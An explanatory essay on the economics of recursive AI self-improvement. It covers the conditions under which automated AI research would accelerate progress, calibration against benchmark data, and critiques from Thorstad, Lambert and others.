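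Researchers can often replace the slow part of a project or do less of it, whereas Amdahl's law treats that part as fixed. If people spend the 10 hours deciding which of several experiments to run, agents could run all of them and leave people with fewer decisions. Cutting the 10 hours to 5 would make the project 10.5 times faster, which is above the supposed limit. The slow part can also grow. If automated experiments produce twice as many results for people to check, and checking takes 20 hours instead of 10, the project runs only about 4 times faster.

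### Automation and acceleration

Research that became ten times faster and stayed at that pace would not be accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, uses a series of models to find out when progress would keep speeding up. The paper distinguishes AI that can improve technology as well as human researchers, at the same cost, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

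Forecasts can concern automation or acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about automation in May 2026, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, about acceleration. The question was whether effective computing power, which combines hardware with better methods, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent.

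The main model in the economists' paper has four quantities:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
- Ȧ ("A dot") is the rate at which researchers add to A.
- C is the capability of AI systems. It rises with A and with the computing power that developers use for training.
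- ε (epsilon) is an elasticity. ε(Ȧ, C), for example, is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when C rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find further improvements. With human labour and computing power fixed, progress in A accelerates if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. It is low, or even negative, if researchers have already found the easy improvements. The product after it measures the strength of the loop through AI capability, and the whole sum is the total elasticity. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate, Ȧ/A, rises only if Ȧ grows by a larger percentage than A.

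Suppose the first term is 0.4. With a fixed number of researchers and no help from AI, each doubling of efficiency would take 52 per cent longer than the last. If the loop adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer. If the loop adds 0.8, the total is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time. The first term is 0.4 in all three cases, so progress can accelerate even though good ideas keep getting harder to find.

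Machines could therefore master every part of AI design without causing an explosion. If full automation raised the pace from one doubling of algorithmic efficiency a year to ten, and the total elasticity were then 0.9, progress would slow from that moment on. People living through this might still well call it an explosion. The first ten doublings, which would make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient, would take 17 months instead of ten years, and efficiency would still be doubling five times a year at the end.

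The condition can also be met while people are still involved, since AI that helps with only some of the work could push the total above 1 for a while. But if people still do an essential part of the work that can't be replaced or reduced, extra capability eventually makes little difference to the rate of progress. ε(Ȧ, C) then falls towards zero, and the acceleration ends.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

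To compare the condition with real data, the economists combined human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity R, research effort. The condition then becomes

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The part in brackets is the return to research. In it, ε(Ȧ, R) measures how strongly improvements respond to research effort, and dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) accounts for the effect of past progress, provided ε(Ȧ, A) is below 1. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The economists assumed that efficiency and effort had both tripled every year, which makes the return 1.

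They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Training with 2.7 times as much computing power adds about 6.5 points. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as more computing power, so they set ε(C, A) at 6.5. The only unknown is then ε(R, C), which must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

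The economists estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The economists assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time and that it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

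These data are very weak. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from the staff poll about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure also measures people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If they account for a third of research spending, a 9 per cent gain in their productivity adds only about 3 per cent to research effort.

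The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models and tenfold a year for all methods together. With the other assumptions unchanged, the first would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent, and the second would lower it to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists left this out because they didn't know how much companies spend on each input.

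An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 2 per cent, the last eight would have had to raise it by about 17 per cent each to produce a fourfold gain, and the condition would now hold. The economists think the effect has grown, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is better to treat the 15 per cent as a reason to collect data than as evidence that an explosion is far away.

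### Growth spurts

Even if the total elasticity rises above 1, it may not stay there. The economists expect AI to improve some parts of model training more than others, and this unevenness could cause what they call growth spurts.

Suppose a training process has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 more units. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, but here it limits how efficient training can become rather than how fast researchers can work. Some components also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no designer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

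The first gains should come where answers are quick to check, as with AlphaEvolve's tile rule. New types of network take much longer to test, so progress could speed up only until agents have made most of the improvements that small tests can confirm, after which more chips might help more than more intelligence.

If research depends on tacit knowledge, progress could come in a similar spurt. Agents would quickly exhaust the problems whose solutions can already be scored reliably, then depend on people to judge which problem to work on next. Progress could speed up again if models learned that judgement from records of past research. The social side of research could also slow agents whenever a group of people has to approve a training run or decide whose results to trust.

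The economists also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. They split C into C₁, the ability to improve algorithms, and C₂, the abilities that affect the wider economy. The loop runs only through C₁, so the condition doesn't contain C₂. Mathematics and programming might advance with C₁ because their results are easy to check, while most other work might lag for the reason Reed gave, a lack of data to learn it from. A narrow system might still broaden by accident, for example if it discovered a way for models to learn new jobs quickly from experience.

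### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence could keep growing fast for long enough to cause an explosion. In one example of the growth he disputes, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims of such extreme growth need very strong evidence, and he warns against assuming a trend will continue just because it has lasted a while. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept following its trend, but growth slowed.

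Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. He accepts that machines may be better than people at handling large stocks of knowledge, but he thinks the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself and will affect any researcher.

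He is probably right about that. But chips kept improving throughout those decades because companies put more and more people and money into the work. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply the extra effort, and the outcome would depend on whether effort grew faster than difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that feedback loops could outweigh diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research.

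Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can run faster and the rest can't, he writes, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This is true if all the processes take equally long to begin with. He also points out that new hardware requires mines, factories and energy that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Such a bottleneck would rule out the fastest scenarios, but could still allow research to run ten or a hundred times faster than it does today.

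He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains on the usual measures.

These comparisons depend on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred times as many. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Intelligence also doesn't have to grow in proportion to computing power to meet the economists' condition, as long as each gain speeds up research enough to produce the next one.

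Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's proportionality thesis is stronger because the Turing example dates from before researchers had made the easy discoveries.

### A weaker claim

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer such critics by arguing for the weak version of the singularity hypothesis. They also defend the strong growth assumptions, using evidence about machine learning and their own mathematical model.

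A weaker claim might be enough to worry about. Suppose ten years of progress happened in one year and research then returned to its old pace. Governments and safety researchers would have had one year to prepare for systems they had expected in ten, even though intelligence would not have grown without limit and Thorstad's arguments about long periods of growth would be unaffected. Thorstad says that weaker economic claims, though highly contentious, deserve serious consideration, so the two sides disagree less about this than the titles of their papers suggest.

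They disagree more clearly about the strong version, and the evidence for it is uncertain. The draft by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assumed by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. Under that assumption, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. The draft gave a 90 per cent interval for this return, based on earlier estimates for several kinds of software. A reader found that the lower end should have been 0.82 instead of 0.082, and Kirk-Giannini agreed. The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so progress could either slow down or speed up.

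The same reader doubted that copies of one AI system add as much as the same number of different people. If doubling effective computing power increased research effort by only half, the return would have to exceed about 1.71, so 1.66 would no longer be enough.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he lists three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

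Some of the friction arises because agents are good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and a few people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long, because similar models suggest similar solutions. He also sees a minor source of friction in how companies allocate billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because he doubts they will hand such decisions over to AI.

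Lambert draws on his experience of training models, and his account fits the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which could run hundreds of experiments but chose poorly among them. But losses alone don't prevent acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R_AI = χ × *a* / σ

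Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and the other steps on the way to a new system. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1. If *a* is twice σ, losing 40 per cent of the benefit leaves R_AI at 1.2, and losing 60 per cent lowers it to 0.8.

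χ can be high even when people remain in the process, if they review the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system whose results keep failing their tests. In the simplest form of the model, extra money and computing power speed up progress without changing R_AI. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether AI is amplifying its own improvement. The length of a development cycle also affects how fast a gain can grow, because the gain grows by a factor of at most R_AI in each cycle. If R_AI is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain grows by at most 44 per cent in a year.

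Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose there are two laboratories, and a gain of 1 in either leads to a further gain of 0.7 in that laboratory and 0.4 in the other. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next round, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. Companies may prevent this by sharing less of their work, even if the machines' ability to design stays the same.

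### Help from outside the laboratory

AI that can't do all the research may still earn money that funds more of it. The money buys chips and data, which help to produce better systems, and those systems earn more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined feedback loops like this one with the effects of automated research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere in the economy led to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

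Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that only people can do limits the overall speed-up from automation. If that share halves every year, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, from 10 times to 20 to 40. This growth depends on whether the remaining work can be automated at that rate, which a simulation can't establish for research taste or for large training runs.

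Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about an 80 per cent chance that the loop through chip production could sustain acceleration by itself. If it could, limits on software research would matter less. But the loop runs through factories and power supplies, so it needs abilities well beyond designing intelligent systems. People can also interrupt it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
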